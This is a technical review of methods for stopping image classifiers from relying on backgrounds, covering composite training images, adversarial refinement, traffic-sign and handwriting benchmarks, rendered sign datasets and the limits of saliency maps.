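A stack might begin with a cow on a dune. The next image adds a camel in front of the cow, and the one after that adds a second cow in front of both animals. The stack grows until step 6 replaces it. Each image has the same probability p of being the last on its stack, so a stack lasts 1/p images on average, or ten images at p = 0.1.

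Readers who compare the two versions of the paper need to watch the letter p. In the 2020 algorithm, Jin and Rinard use it for the probability of reusing the background, and in 2021 for the probability of resampling it. A value of 0.1 gives chains of ten images under the later definition and of about 1.1 images under the earlier one. It would help to know which value they used. The appendices of the 2021 paper list learning rates, blur sizes and numbers of epochs for every experiment, but no value for p, and the README in charlesjin's code repository *synthetic_data* has none either. (The README differs from the paper on another point, which matters for the accuracy figures: it describes keeping the model that did best on the test set, whereas the appendix describes keeping the one that did best on the training set.)

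The theorem relates K to R for a given classifier. It does not cover how K changes during training, so it does not prove that this procedure minimises context bias. The procedure might also fail for two reasons. First, K is an average over backgrounds drawn from the context space, and a dune with a half-hidden cow may be quite unlike anything in that space. A classifier could learn to ignore leftover cows and still respond to the colour of the sand. Second, the procedure assumes that the last training image is misleading without measuring its bias, and this assumption becomes less likely to hold as the classifier improves. The evidence for the heuristic is therefore experimental. On all three of the paper's benchmarks, reusing training images led to higher accuracy than drawing random backgrounds, though the margin was small on one of them.

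### What the object left behind gives away

The 2020 sampling plan was meant to keep backgrounds from predicting labels. Greedy Bias Correction with two classes only partly meets that goal, but it does balance the original background across the labels. Because the labels alternate, a dune that stays in use for ten images appears behind five cows and five camels, and the two counts differ by at most one over a chain of any length. Random draws would not balance them as evenly.

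But alternation creates a new correlation. The leftover object always has the opposite label to the object in front, so a cow in the background means the right answer is "camel". Only the images that follow a resampling have no leftover object. A classifier that used the leftover object when there was one, and guessed otherwise, would be right on a fraction 1 − p/2 of the training images, or 95% at p = 0.1.

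This shortcut is unusual because a network has to recognise cows to use it. A network that had learned it would count some evidence of cows against the label "cow". In a photograph of a herd, for example, it would count the cows at the back as evidence that the animal in front is a camel.

How much of the earlier object remains visible depends on how the new one is pasted. In their traffic sign experiments, Jin and Rinard paste the new sign over the background at full opacity, at a random scale between 0.65 and 1.05. A sign at the smallest scale covers only about 38% of the area of a sign with the same shape at the largest scale, so most of the old sign can show around the new one. For handwritten digits and characters, they blend object and background at a ratio of 2 to 1. If the blend covers the whole picture, the new object has a weight of 2/3, the one before it 2/9 and the one before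 that 2/27. The original background has a weight of 1/9 after two objects and 1/243 after five, so the background behind the newest object soon consists almost entirely of older ones.

The remedy is to choose each label independently of the previous one. With two classes, a coin toss in step 5 would be enough. Jin and Rinard's algorithm for many classes does much the same with random permutations. It keeps a list of N backgrounds, one for each class, and works in rounds.

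1. At the start of a round, draw N new backgrounds.
2. Shuffle the list, so that each class receives one background at random.
3. For each class, draw an object, paste it onto the background that the class has received, refine the composite and add it to the training batch.
4. Store each refined composite in the list under the class of its object.
5. Replace each entry in the list by a new background with probability p.
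6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the batch is full, and only then update the classifier.

After the shuffle, the object behind a cow is equally likely to belong to any of the N classes, including cow. The leftover object's class is therefore independent of the label and does not help the classifier predict it. With N = 2, the shuffle is equivalent to the coin toss, so the general algorithm differs from the two-class version even when there are only two classes. The experiments all have more than two classes and apparently use the general algorithm, so they should be free of the correlation that alternation creates.

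The drawback of independence is that the original background is now paired with random labels, whereas alternation balanced the labels almost exactly, so three of the five images in a chain may well show a cow on the same dune. This does little harm as long as the program keeps making new composites.

The printed pseudocode, however, reintroduces a weaker link between background and class. It adds each new composite to the list immediately, while classes later in the loop are still collecting their backgrounds. In the first pass of a round, the first class always gets a new background without any object on it. The last class gets one only one time in N, and otherwise gets a composite that was just made. A background without a leftover object is therefore more likely to belong to a class early in the loop. The effect is modest. A classifier that always chose the first class for such backgrounds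 would be right with probability 2/(N + 1), about twice the rate of random guessing. Writing the new composites to a second list and swapping the lists after the pass avoids the problem.

The rounds also limit the effect of the missing value of p, which would considerably change the mix of reused and new backgrounds but could not make a chain continue from one round to the next. In the experiments on traffic signs and digits, a batch contains five examples of each class. If the batch corresponds to one round, the program replaces all backgrounds after five passes. With the second list in place, a chain grows by at most one image per pass, so it cannot exceed five images even at p = 0. The share of composites on a new background is then (1 + 4p)/5, which is 20% at p = 0, 28% at p = 0.1 and 60% at p = 0.5. The printed pseudocode allows longer chains within a round, because a composite stored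 early in a pass can serve as a background later in the same pass.

### Refinement

Only the refinement step depends on the classifier, so a programmer could produce the whole sequence of unrefined composites before training starts. Refinement adapts each image to the classifier's current weaknesses using *projected gradient descent*, the standard method of adversarial training.

The method starts from a composite and its label. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than a set limit ε from its original value, the method moves it back to the limit, a correction called projection. After several steps, the picture looks nearly the same to a person but is harder to classify correctly. The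 classifier then trains on the changed picture with the original label.

For traffic signs, Jin and Rinard took eight steps of 2/255 of the brightness range and limited the total change to ε = 4/255 "for the foreground only". A pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches this limit after two steps, and the remaining six adjust the pattern. It is unclear from this wording whether the background stayed fixed or could change without a limit, in which case eight steps could shift it by up to 16/255. For digits and characters, they took eight steps of 1.6/255 without a projection, so only the number and size of the steps limited the change, to 12.8/255. This is about 5% of the range and roughly three times the foreground limit for signs.

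The reason to add refinement is that the training data are so limited. Each class has only one drawing, so even after random tilting and blurring, fine details such as the exact shade along an edge may separate the classes perfectly on the screen but vanish in a photograph. A classifier trained on refined images can make little use of details that disappear when pixels change by 4/255, so it has to find features large enough to survive that change. Refinement may also make the objects more robust to their backgrounds, but it works on each image separately and does not balance backgrounds across labels.

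Refinement can work against reuse, because the refined image becomes the next background, including its altered pixels. With two classes, refinement shifts a picture of a cow slightly towards "camel", and the next object placed on it is a camel. The altered pixels therefore favour the right answer, although the reused background was meant to favour the wrong one. The whole cow in the background probably outweighs them. With many classes, the shift has no fixed relation to the next label, so the conflict mostly disappears.

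Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found this in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, using linear regression on data with separate core and spurious features. The effect depended on how they limited the changes made to the features during training. Reliance on spurious features rose when they limited the sum of the absolute changes to all features (the ℓ₁ norm) or the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ₂). When they limited the change to each feature separately (ℓ∞), it rose only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

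A small calculation explains the difference. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature have the same scale and both agree with the label. A model gets the same score with a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of 1/2 on each. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights, which is ε in both cases, so spreading the weight does not reduce the shift. Under an ℓ₂ limit, the shift is ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, and spreading reduces it from ε to 0.71ε. Under an ℓ₁ limit, only the largest weight counts, and spreading reduces the shift to 0.5ε. Training against the ℓ₂ or ℓ₁ attacker therefore rewards the model for using the spurious feature as well. If the spurious feature has twice the scale of the core one, a weight of 1/2 on it alone gives the full score and halves the shift even under the ℓ∞ limit, so training against any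 of the three attackers can favor the spurious feature over the core one.

The harm is not inevitable. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) re-examines the conclusion for smaller perturbation limits and identifies counterexamples, with the conditions under which they arise. Jin and Rinard use a fairly small ℓ∞ limit for traffic signs, and if the backgrounds are independent of the labels, there is no lasting spurious correlation for refinement to strengthen. The two-class procedure is at greater risk, because the animal left in the background predicts the label in most of the procedure's images and may be larger than the one in the foreground.

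## Traffic signs and characters learned from one picture per class

Jin and Rinard tested their method on three recognition tasks, and in each the network learned from a single clean picture per class. The test images were real photographs and handwriting.

The first task is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes, each cropped to roughly the size of the sign. Training started from 43 pictograms, the flat drawings found in a highway code. The second task is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for which training started from the ten digits of a computer font. The third is Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, for which training started from one font character per class. Jin and Rinard generated every training image from these pictures and used no photographs, even as backgrounds. They trained the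 convolutional networks from scratch.

The networks received slightly more information than "one picture per class" suggests. A program creates each training image by distorting the picture anew, for example by tilting, rescaling or blurring it, and the experimenters chose the range of each distortion. Choosing a range of tilts that suits roadside photographs gives the networks information about such photographs, even if nobody labelled one.

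### Five ways of choosing the background

Jin and Rinard trained five variants for each task. The simplest puts every object on a new random background. The second reuses each random background for several objects. The third adds refinement, the small adversarial changes to the pixels. The fourth uses earlier training images as backgrounds, without refinement, and the fifth combines all these techniques. The table gives each variant's percentage accuracy on the real test images.

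| Training variant | Signs (GTSRB) | Digits (MNIST) | Characters (Omniglot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random backgrounds | 72.0 | 81.9 | 71.9 |
| Reused random backgrounds | 72.1 | 88.3 | 69.8 |
| Refinement | 86.4 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| Training images as backgrounds | 87.3 | 89.2 | 80.5 |
| Everything | 95.9 | 90.2 | 92.2 |

Reusing random backgrounds raised accuracy on signs by only 0.1 points, or about a dozen of the 12,630 photographs in the test set. We would expect a gain this small from the arithmetic of the sampling plan when the supply of new backgrounds is unlimited.

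Using training images as backgrounds raised accuracy on signs by 15.3 points, so the content of the backgrounds mattered much more than how often they were reused. A sign left in the background is misleading evidence, as Jin and Rinard intended, but it also adds clutter, with the sharp edges and strong colours that a street has and a random background may lack. The five variants do not show which of these effects explains the gain. One could test this by pasting signs over drawings of other objects, which would add clutter without the misleading evidence.

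On traffic signs, refinement alone cut the error rate from 28.0% to 13.6%, and using training images as backgrounds alone cut it to 12.7%. If the two effects were independent, combining them would leave an error rate of about 6.2%. The full method reached 4.1%, so the two seem to reinforce each other on signs.

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Jin and Rinard may have chosen which models to report by their scores on the test set. The README in charlesjin's code repository describes checking those scores every five epochs (passes through the training data) and reports that accuracy at the final epoch is typically a few percentage points lower. If the README is right, the difference between 86.4% and 87.3% on signs is too small to be meaningful, and so are the differences among the last three rows for digits. The rise from 72.0% to 95.9% is too large to explain this way.

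### Handwriting on blank paper

Results on the digits and characters also improved, but they are weak evidence about background shortcuts because MNIST and Omniglot images have plain backgrounds. A network whose predictions vary greatly with the background could still score well if it classified images with blank backgrounds correctly. These test sets also cannot show whether a network has linked a background feature to a label, because that feature is the same in every test image.

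Most of the gains must have come from something other than breaking background correlations. Refinement alone accounts for 94% of the total improvement on digits and 93% on characters, compared with 60% on signs. This is probably because font characters and handwriting differ in the details of their strokes, and refinement makes those details unreliable during training. Reusing random backgrounds raised accuracy on digits by 6.4 points but lowered it on characters by 2.1, and it is hard to explain both results by background correlations.

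A later paper, *Learning from One and Only One Shot* (2022), does about as well on Omniglot without any backgrounds. It treats each image as a painting on a rubber canvas and measures how much the canvas and the colours must change to turn one image into another. A new digit gets the label of the example that needs the least distortion. The error rate on Omniglot was 6.75%, compared with 7.8% for Jin and Rinard (92.2% accuracy). On MNIST, the method reached 80% accuracy with the first training image of each digit and 90% with the first four. Jin and Rinard's 90.2% on digits is well above the 80%, although a font digit would seem to be a worse starting point than a handwritten one. This suggests that their program's distortions contributed a lot.

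Omniglot scores are not always comparable, because researchers use the name for tasks of different difficulty. In the original task, the classifier sees one image of a new character and must find the same character among 20 images from the same alphabet. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) explains that many later papers drew the candidates from different alphabets, which is easier because characters of one alphabet tend to look alike. On the original task, the BPL model, which represents a character as a sequence of pen strokes, had an error rate of 3.3%, comparable to people's. An error rate of 7.8% would be respectable on the original task but less impressive on the easier one.

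### An adversary confined to the background

High accuracy on GTSRB does not prove that a network ignores backgrounds either, since a network trained on the benchmark's own photographs is tested on similar streets. Jin and Rinard therefore used an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, as refinement does, but changes only background pixels. A context-agnostic classifier would give the same answer before and after the attack.

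The network trained on composites remained accurate. The accuracy of a network trained on the real photographs fell sharply, even though the signs themselves were unchanged.

One possible cause is that the benchmark's 39,209 training photographs show only about 1,300 physical signs, each captured in about 30 frames as a camera passed. Each background therefore appears about 30 times with the same label, which makes the typical accidental correlation between a background feature and a label about five times as large as it would be with 39,209 independent photographs.

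But the collapse is not a clean measurement of that shortcut, because networks trained in the ordinary way tend to fail under small, well-aimed changes anywhere in a picture, even when they have not learned to associate particular backgrounds with particular signs. The network trained on composites was also trained against almost the same attack during refinement, so some of its advantage must come from that training. A more informative comparison would use a network trained on real photographs with the same refinement, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the backgrounds.

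The attack is also a much harsher measure than the average context bias in Jin and Rinard's theorem, because the adversary looks for the worst background it can reach. If a classifier recognises a sign on 99% of backgrounds, an adversary who tries 100 random ones has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that fools it, and an adversary who follows the gradient searches much more efficiently. A network can therefore fail the attack badly and still make few mistakes on the backgrounds likely to occur in use. The attack matters most when sabotage is a concern or the backgrounds are unknown.

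### The comparison with SynSign

Realistic backgrounds may not be worth the trouble. Jin and Rinard's network, trained on pictograms placed on top of other pictograms, scored 95.9% on real signs. They compare this with 79.2% for a network trained only on SynSign, a set of 100,000 synthetic traffic signs on realistic backgrounds.

The 79.2% figure comes from another group, Saito, Ushiku and Harada (2017), who measured it as a baseline for a different purpose in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They used a network design from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They drew 31,367 photographs at random for adaptation and tested the network on the rest. Since 31,367 is exactly 80% of the benchmark's training photographs, they apparently tested on the other 7,842 and not on the official test set. Adding batch normalisation,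 a layer that standardises the network's internal signals, alone lowered the score from 79.2% to 75.7%.

The two results differ in network, test images and training procedure as well as in backgrounds. The closer match for a network trained plainly on SynSign is the plainest of Jin and Rinard's variants, which scored 72.0%. The realistic backgrounds score seven points higher in that comparison, but with so many other differences, neither comparison can settle whether realism helps.

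Saito and colleagues' own method addressed the gap between synthetic and real signs by adding unlabeled real photographs. Two classifiers trained on SynSign label each photograph. If they agree and at least one assigns the label a probability above 0.9, a third classifier trains on the photograph with that label. This raised accuracy to 96.2%. In the same comparison, Ganin and Lempitsky's method, which trains a network to represent synthetic and real images so similarly that a second classifier cannot tell them apart, reached 88.7%. Jin and Rinard reached about the same accuracy as Saito and colleagues with 43 drawings and no real photographs.

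The results above are now out of date. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.3% on GTSRB for a network trained only on carefully rendered signs, against 99.9% for the same kind of network trained on the benchmark's photographs and 76.4% for one trained on signs from a driving simulator. Some systems no longer train on signs at all. In *SignRAG* (Zhu, 2025), a general vision-language model describes a sign in words, the system looks up the description in a database of official designs, and a language model chooses among the closest candidates. It identified 95.58% of clean reference images and 82.45% of signs in real road data. The road data contains a different collection of signs from GTSRB, so the 82.45% is not directly comparable with the GTSRB scores.

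### Signs pasted onto unrelated photographs

A better test of realism changes only the backgrounds. *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020) reports several such tests on a harder task, in which a program has to draw a box around each sign in a whole street scene and name its class.

They pasted official sign designs onto photographs from Microsoft COCO, a large collection of everyday pictures. First they threw out every picture whose labels mentioned a car, a bus, a traffic light, a stop sign or anything else to do with traffic, and those that were too small, which left 58,078. For each training image, the program then

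1. changes the brightness and contrast of a photograph at random;
2. turns, tilts and rescales the signs, and often groups several together as on a real pole;
3. shifts each sign's brightness towards that of the patch it will cover;
4. adds noise, pastes the signs and fades their edges;
5. blurs the whole picture.

A standard detector, pretrained on ordinary photographs, was then trained on 70,000 of these composites. Jin and Rinard's networks, by contrast, were trained without any photographs.

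Tabelini and colleagues scored the detector by *mean average precision*. For each class of sign, one ranks the detections from most to least confident and, going down the list, plots the share of detections that are correct against the share of real signs found. The area under this curve is the average precision, and the score is its mean over the classes. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The next table gives the scores, in percent, on street scenes from three countries.

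| Training images | Belgium | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real street scenes | 85.50 | 89.28 | 79.50 |
| Signs pasted on unrelated photographs | 80.28 | 83.12 | 91.75 |
| Signs pasted on random noise | 71.61 | 63.99 | 76.66 |
| Pasted signs and real scenes together | 89.64 | 92.25 | – |

Training on pasted signs beat training on real scenes in Germany because the German set of real scenes is small. In Belgium and China, training on pasted signs scored 5 to 6 points lower than training on the real scenes, and matching the pasted signs took about 2,000 real Belgian images or 1,250 real Chinese ones. Adding the pasted signs to the real scenes improved results in both countries.

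Detectors trained with noise backgrounds scored between 9 and 19 points lower everywhere than those trained with unrelated photographs. (For Germany the paper prints a difference of 14.17, but its scores differ by 15.09.) Most of the loss came from false alarms. Tabelini and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on noise does not learn what a background is. In Jin and Rinard's task, a GTSRB classifier is always shown a sign and only has to identify which one it is, whereas a detector has to reject nearly everything in the picture. The detector's backgrounds therefore also have to serve as examples of "no sign here", which noise fails to provide. The result doesn't imply that noise would harm a classifier as much.

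### How much realism mattered

On the German test, traffic scenes were worse backgrounds for traffic signs than unrelated photographs, as the following table shows. Each row changes only one part of the recipe.

| Change to the recipe | Score on German scenes |
|---|---|
| None | 91.75 |
| Traffic pictures left in the collection | 87.01 |
| Only traffic pictures as backgrounds | 86.88 |
| No grouping of signs | 86.77 |
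| More elaborate blending (Poisson) | 86.00 |
| No fading of edges | 83.02 |
| No added noise | 70.52 |
| No blur | 55.74 |
| No random brightness and contrast | 54.82 |
| No turning, tilting or rescaling | 46.11 |
| No matching of the sign's brightness | 22.86 |

Tabelini and colleagues had expected the traffic pictures to do harm because some contain unmarked real signs, which teach the detector to treat real signs as background. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fully fit the results. A collection of only traffic pictures should contain many more unmarked signs than the full collection, yet the two scores differ by just 0.13 points. Traffic pictures alone also offer fewer and less varied backgrounds, which may account for some of the loss.

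On the Chinese test, Tabelini and colleagues could use street scenes known to contain no signs, and these raised the score by 2.12 points over unrelated photographs. This variant also had more data, so even that small gain may not be due to realism. Street scenes seem to be good backgrounds when someone has checked them for signs, but the method was meant to avoid that kind of manual work.

Leaving out the street has a price that shows up in the mistakes. In a preliminary study of the same method, Torres, Paixão and colleagues (2019), in *Effortless Deep Training for Traffic Sign Detection Using Templates and Arbitrary Natural Images*, trained a detector only to locate German signs, without naming them. It scored 95.66%, with a standard deviation of 0.53 over ten runs, and training on real scenes did 3.39 points better. About half of the false alarms were other things found on roads, such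 as rear-view mirrors, headlights and other kinds of sign. The training photographs contained few of these, since the filter had removed them along with the traffic, and the detector had never had occasion to learn that a round, shiny mirror is not a sign. (Torres and colleagues were also stricter with themselves than the README suggests Jin and Rinard were. They chose their own model by its score on synthetic images and gave the competing models the benefit of their best result.)

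The largest losses in the table come from leaving out adjustments to the sign itself. The score falls by almost 69 points without the step that matches a sign's brightness to its surroundings, and by 46 without tilting and rescaling, compared with about 5 when the backgrounds are the wrong kind of photograph. A bright sign in a dark scene is easy to find, so a detector trained on such signs will presumably miss the dull ones on real roads. Matching the brightness does not harm classification, even though it makes the object depend on its background, because the adjustment follows the same rule for every class and a dark patch darkens a stop sign just as it would a speed limit sign.

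Jin and Rinard placed signs in front of other signs, and Tabelini and colleagues placed them over pictures with no road. Neither kind of background was realistic, but models trained on either worked on real photographs. Backgrounds apparently need enough structure to compete with the object, and a detector's backgrounds must also include things it is likely to confuse with a sign. Resembling the place of use is one way to do this, but not the only way. Blending the edges more realistically lowered the score by 5.75 points. Realism seems to help more when applied to the object's lighting, angle and blur.

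## Rendered traffic signs with the background correlation switched on and off

Tabelini and colleagues varied the photographs behind their signs but never correlated the background with the class of sign, so they could not measure how such a correlation affects a network. For *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (2025), Sielemann, Barner and colleagues rendered six datasets of German traffic signs, each with 82 classes, 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. The datasets differ only in whether the background is correlated with the class and in how much the camera angle varies.

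### Usual surroundings and random ones

In the three correlated datasets, each sign appears in the surroundings where the German traffic code makes it most likely. Warnings of wild animals appear in the countryside and warnings of children in town, while some classes can appear in either. In the three uncorrelated datasets, the program picks each sign's surroundings at random from a common pool of 70 urban and 70 natural scenes. Each group of three has one dataset with only frontal views, one with moderate variation in camera angle and one with twice as much variation. In the last, the typical sideways turn is about 27 degrees.

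The same signs appear in all six datasets, so a difference between two networks cannot come from one of them being trained on cleaner signs. *Synthetische Daten, die die Realität ersetzen können*, a magazine article for general readers by Sielemann, Wolf and colleagues, shows one sign with identical scratches at three angles and in two places.

The correlation has no exceptions, but it carries little information. Knowing whether a scene is urban or natural gives at most 1 bit, and picking one of 82 classes takes log₂ 82 ≈ 6.4 bits. A classifier given only the kind of scene would be right 2.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing. The background can help a network choose between two similar signs, but it is not enough to identify a sign, whereas grass can be enough for a network to predict a cow.

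### How the scene lights the sign

Sielemann and colleagues had built the rendering pipeline for an earlier dataset, Synset Signset Germany, which has 105,500 images of 211 classes. The pipeline makes an image in five steps.

1. A program takes the clean design of a sign from Wikipedia, fades its colours and adds a random pattern of dirt and scratches.
2. A generative network turns the result into a realistic worn surface. It learned to do this from photographs of more than 200 worn signs supplied by the city of Karlsruhe.
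3. The program mounts the sign on a pole and surrounds it with a panoramic photograph. In three quarters of the images it also adds a tree, which may cast a shadow on the sign.
4. Rendering software computes the picture, along with an exact mask of the sign.
5. The program imitates the faults of a camera, such as wrong exposure, motion blur and noise.

In the six datasets, Sielemann and colleagues left out additional signs on the same pole, which might have drawn a network's attention away from the main sign.

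The panorama in step 3 is both the backdrop and the source of light, a technique called image-based lighting. A sign under a street lamp at night is darker than the same sign at noon and has a different colour. The background therefore changes the object's own pixels, which would stay the same if the object were simply pasted in.

The correlation can therefore also affect the lighting on the sign itself. Night scenes make up 13 of the 70 urban scenes but only 4 of the 70 natural ones, because Sielemann and colleagues found fewer natural panoramas taken at night. If urban and natural scenes are equally common, the odds that a sign shown at night is in an urban scene are 13 to 4. A network trained on the correlated images could learn this from the sign's pixels even if a mask hid everything else. Drawing scenes from the common pool also breaks this link, because the scene determines the lighting.

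The renderings are close to real signs but not equivalent. On GTSRB, a network trained on images from the renderer later used for the six datasets scored 1.7 points lower than one trained on real photographs. The network trained on real photographs scored only 87.4% on the renderings, which suggests that the renderings are harder to classify. The pipeline does not simulate the reflective coating that makes real signs shine in headlights, so its night scenes are probably the least realistic.

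### A small effect on accuracy

Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset. ConvNeXt-Small and the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny share a modern design, while ResNet50 has an older one. The table gives accuracy in percent after 100 passes through the training data, averaged over three runs. "Random" means the uncorrelated setting and "usual" means the correlated one. The training setting comes before the arrow and the test setting after it.

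| Network | Camera variation | Random → random | Usual → random | Random → usual | Usual → usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | none | 99.83 | 99.80 | 99.88 | 99.89 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | medium | 99.84 | 99.81 | 99.84 | 99.85 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | high | 99.38 | 99.30 | 99.34 | 99.35 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | none | 99.80 | 99.75 | 99.85 | 99.86 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | medium | 99.82 | 99.78 | 99.82 | 99.83 |
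| ConvNeXt-Tiny | high | 99.31 | 99.24 | 99.28 | 99.31 |
| ResNet50 | none | 99.77 | 99.74 | 99.81 | 99.83 |
| ResNet50 | medium | 99.77 | 99.73 | 99.75 | 99.78 |
| ResNet50 | high | 99.21 | 99.20 | 99.15 | 99.19 |

On test images with random surroundings, the networks trained on usual surroundings did worse than those trained on random surroundings in all nine rows, by an average of 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 of the 49,200 test images. The largest loss was for ConvNeXt-Small with high camera variation, where the error rate was 0.70% instead of 0.62%. On test images with usual surroundings, the networks trained on usual surroundings did better in all nine rows, by an average of 0.02 points, or about 9 images.

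These comparisons use the same test images for both networks. Comparing one network's scores on the two test sets would mix the effect of the correlation with a difference in difficulty between the sets. With frontal views, ConvNeXt-Small trained on random surroundings had no correlation to learn, but it still scored higher on signs in their usual places (99.88% against 99.83%).

Sielemann and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001 for the gain on usual surroundings. They tested 54 pairs of results, but half of these come from the same training runs as the other half, at a different epoch, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. It is still fairly persuasive, because all nine rows agree.

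The effect is small partly because the signs are nearly always legible. The surroundings would matter if a sign were blurred, as in the magazine article's example of a speed limit that could be 30 or 80. A street of houses makes 30 more likely, which would be a sensible inference on real roads. The differences are also much smaller than the 1.7-point gap on GTSRB between training on rendered images and training on real ones, so their size may not carry over to real roads. The training and test images apparently share the same 140 scenes, so the experiment does not test new kinds of places.

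### How much importance the background received

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that contributed to a network's output. People often use these maps to look for shortcuts, on the assumption that a sound classifier relies on the object. Sielemann and colleagues tested this assumption with two common methods. For Kernel SHAP, they divided each image into 49 squares, blanked out many combinations of them and estimated each square's contribution from the changes in the network's score. GradCAM instead takes the feature maps of a late layer that still has a spatial layout and weights each map by how strongly the score depends on it.

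For each map, Sielemann and colleagues divided the positive importance on the sign by the positive importance in the whole image. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the background's share, shown below in percent. All figures come from the same 16,400 test images, which show signs from the front in their usual surroundings.

| Network | Camera variation in training | SHAP, random | SHAP, usual | GradCAM, random | GradCAM, usual |
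|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | none | 34.1 | 36.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | medium | 34.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | high | 35.6 | 36.1 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | none | 36.4 | 38.1 | 18.5 | 31.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | medium | 36.4 | 37.5 | 18.4 | 29.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | high | 35.7 | 37.1 | 15.6 | 23.3 |
| ResNet50 | none | 25.8 | 26.9 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| ResNet50 | medium | 26.4 | 27.0 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
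| ResNet50 | high | 26.3 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

Training with the correlation, on signs in their usual surroundings, raised the background's share of the importance in eight of nine comparisons under SHAP, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, and in seven of nine under GradCAM, by 0.4 to 12.8 points. Without the correlation, in networks trained on random surroundings, the background's share was still 26% to 36% under SHAP.

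A single map is therefore hard to interpret. A background share of about 36% under SHAP could come from ConvNeXt-Tiny trained without the correlation or ConvNeXt-Small trained with it. The choice of network changed the share by about 10 points, several times more than the correlation did. SHAP and GradCAM also gave opposite results for ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views: the correlation raised the background's share by 2.6 points under SHAP and lowered it by 4.1 points under GradCAM. The maps seem to come from only one training run per dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance differences in the starting weights.

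Sielemann and colleagues expected more camera variation to draw the networks' attention to the edges of the sign, where distortion from the viewing angle is visible. They found only weak support for this, although their magazine article presents it as a clear effect. For networks trained on random surroundings, the SHAP share rose with camera variation for ConvNeXt-Small but fell slightly for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Testing on frontal views may have hidden an effect, because those images contain no such distortion.

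### Looking at the background to find the outline

A network can also use the background to detect the sign's shape. A triangular outline rules out most of the 82 classes, but detecting it requires comparing the sign's edge with the background just beyond it. To test this explanation, Sielemann and colleagues trained more networks, each on 25 classes of signs with the same shape, so that the outline no longer helped to tell the classes apart. The next table gives the background's SHAP share for ConvNeXt-Small trained with medium camera variation.

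| Shape of test signs | All shapes, random surroundings | All shapes, usual surroundings | One shape, usual surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 33.3 | 35.3 | 31.2 |
| Triangle | 38.4 | 41.8 | 34.4 |
| Rectangle | 27.0 | 27.8 | 24.7 |

Restricting the task to one shape lowered the background's share by 3 to 7 points here and by up to 8 points for the other two networks. The shares in the last column are even lower than those in the first. Saliency maps would therefore make a network trained with the background correlation look less reliant on the background than one trained without it, only because its task did not require outlines.

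The shape of the sign may not explain the whole drop, because the single-shape networks also had fewer classes and fewer training images. Geometry partly explains the differences between the rows. A triangle fills half of its bounding box, a circle about 79% and an upright rectangle all of it, so importance spread evenly over the box would put the rows in the same order.

### Checking whether compositing worked

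The background's share is therefore unlikely to fall to zero in a classifier trained on composites, and a high share does not prove that the classifier still relies on a shortcut. A fairer test compares the classifier with a control network of the same design, trained on correlated backgrounds and tested on the same images. Other experiments give reasons to doubt even this comparison.

Saliency maps can highlight a feature because it is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of the watermark area in the maps. Whether the watermark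 had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%, although networks trained on the predictive watermark did much worse once it stopped being informative. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also found that maps could highlight a suspicious feature that a network did not rely on. The maps were less effective at detecting a blurred background that a network did rely on.

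A saliency map can also highlight the object when a shortcut has caused the error. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to associate a coloured patch with sheep, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. GradCAM highlighted the sheep in these images because there was no patch to highlight. The same could happen when a classifier mislabels an object that appears without its usual background.

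Changing the background and checking whether a model's answers change is more informative than inspecting its GradCAM maps. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) added noise either to the object or to its background and compared the loss of accuracy. By this measure, models differed widely in how much they depended on the background, yet their GradCAM maps overlapped with the object to a similar degree.

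Training a network to produce better-looking maps does not solve the problem either. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and correlated the label with a cue, which was a corner patch, the background or a tint over the whole image. Penalties used in training increased the share of the maps' importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the cue was random. Training with everything except the clothing masked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and colleagues checked what a network relied on by comparing its accuracy on the clothing alone with its accuracy on the cue alone.

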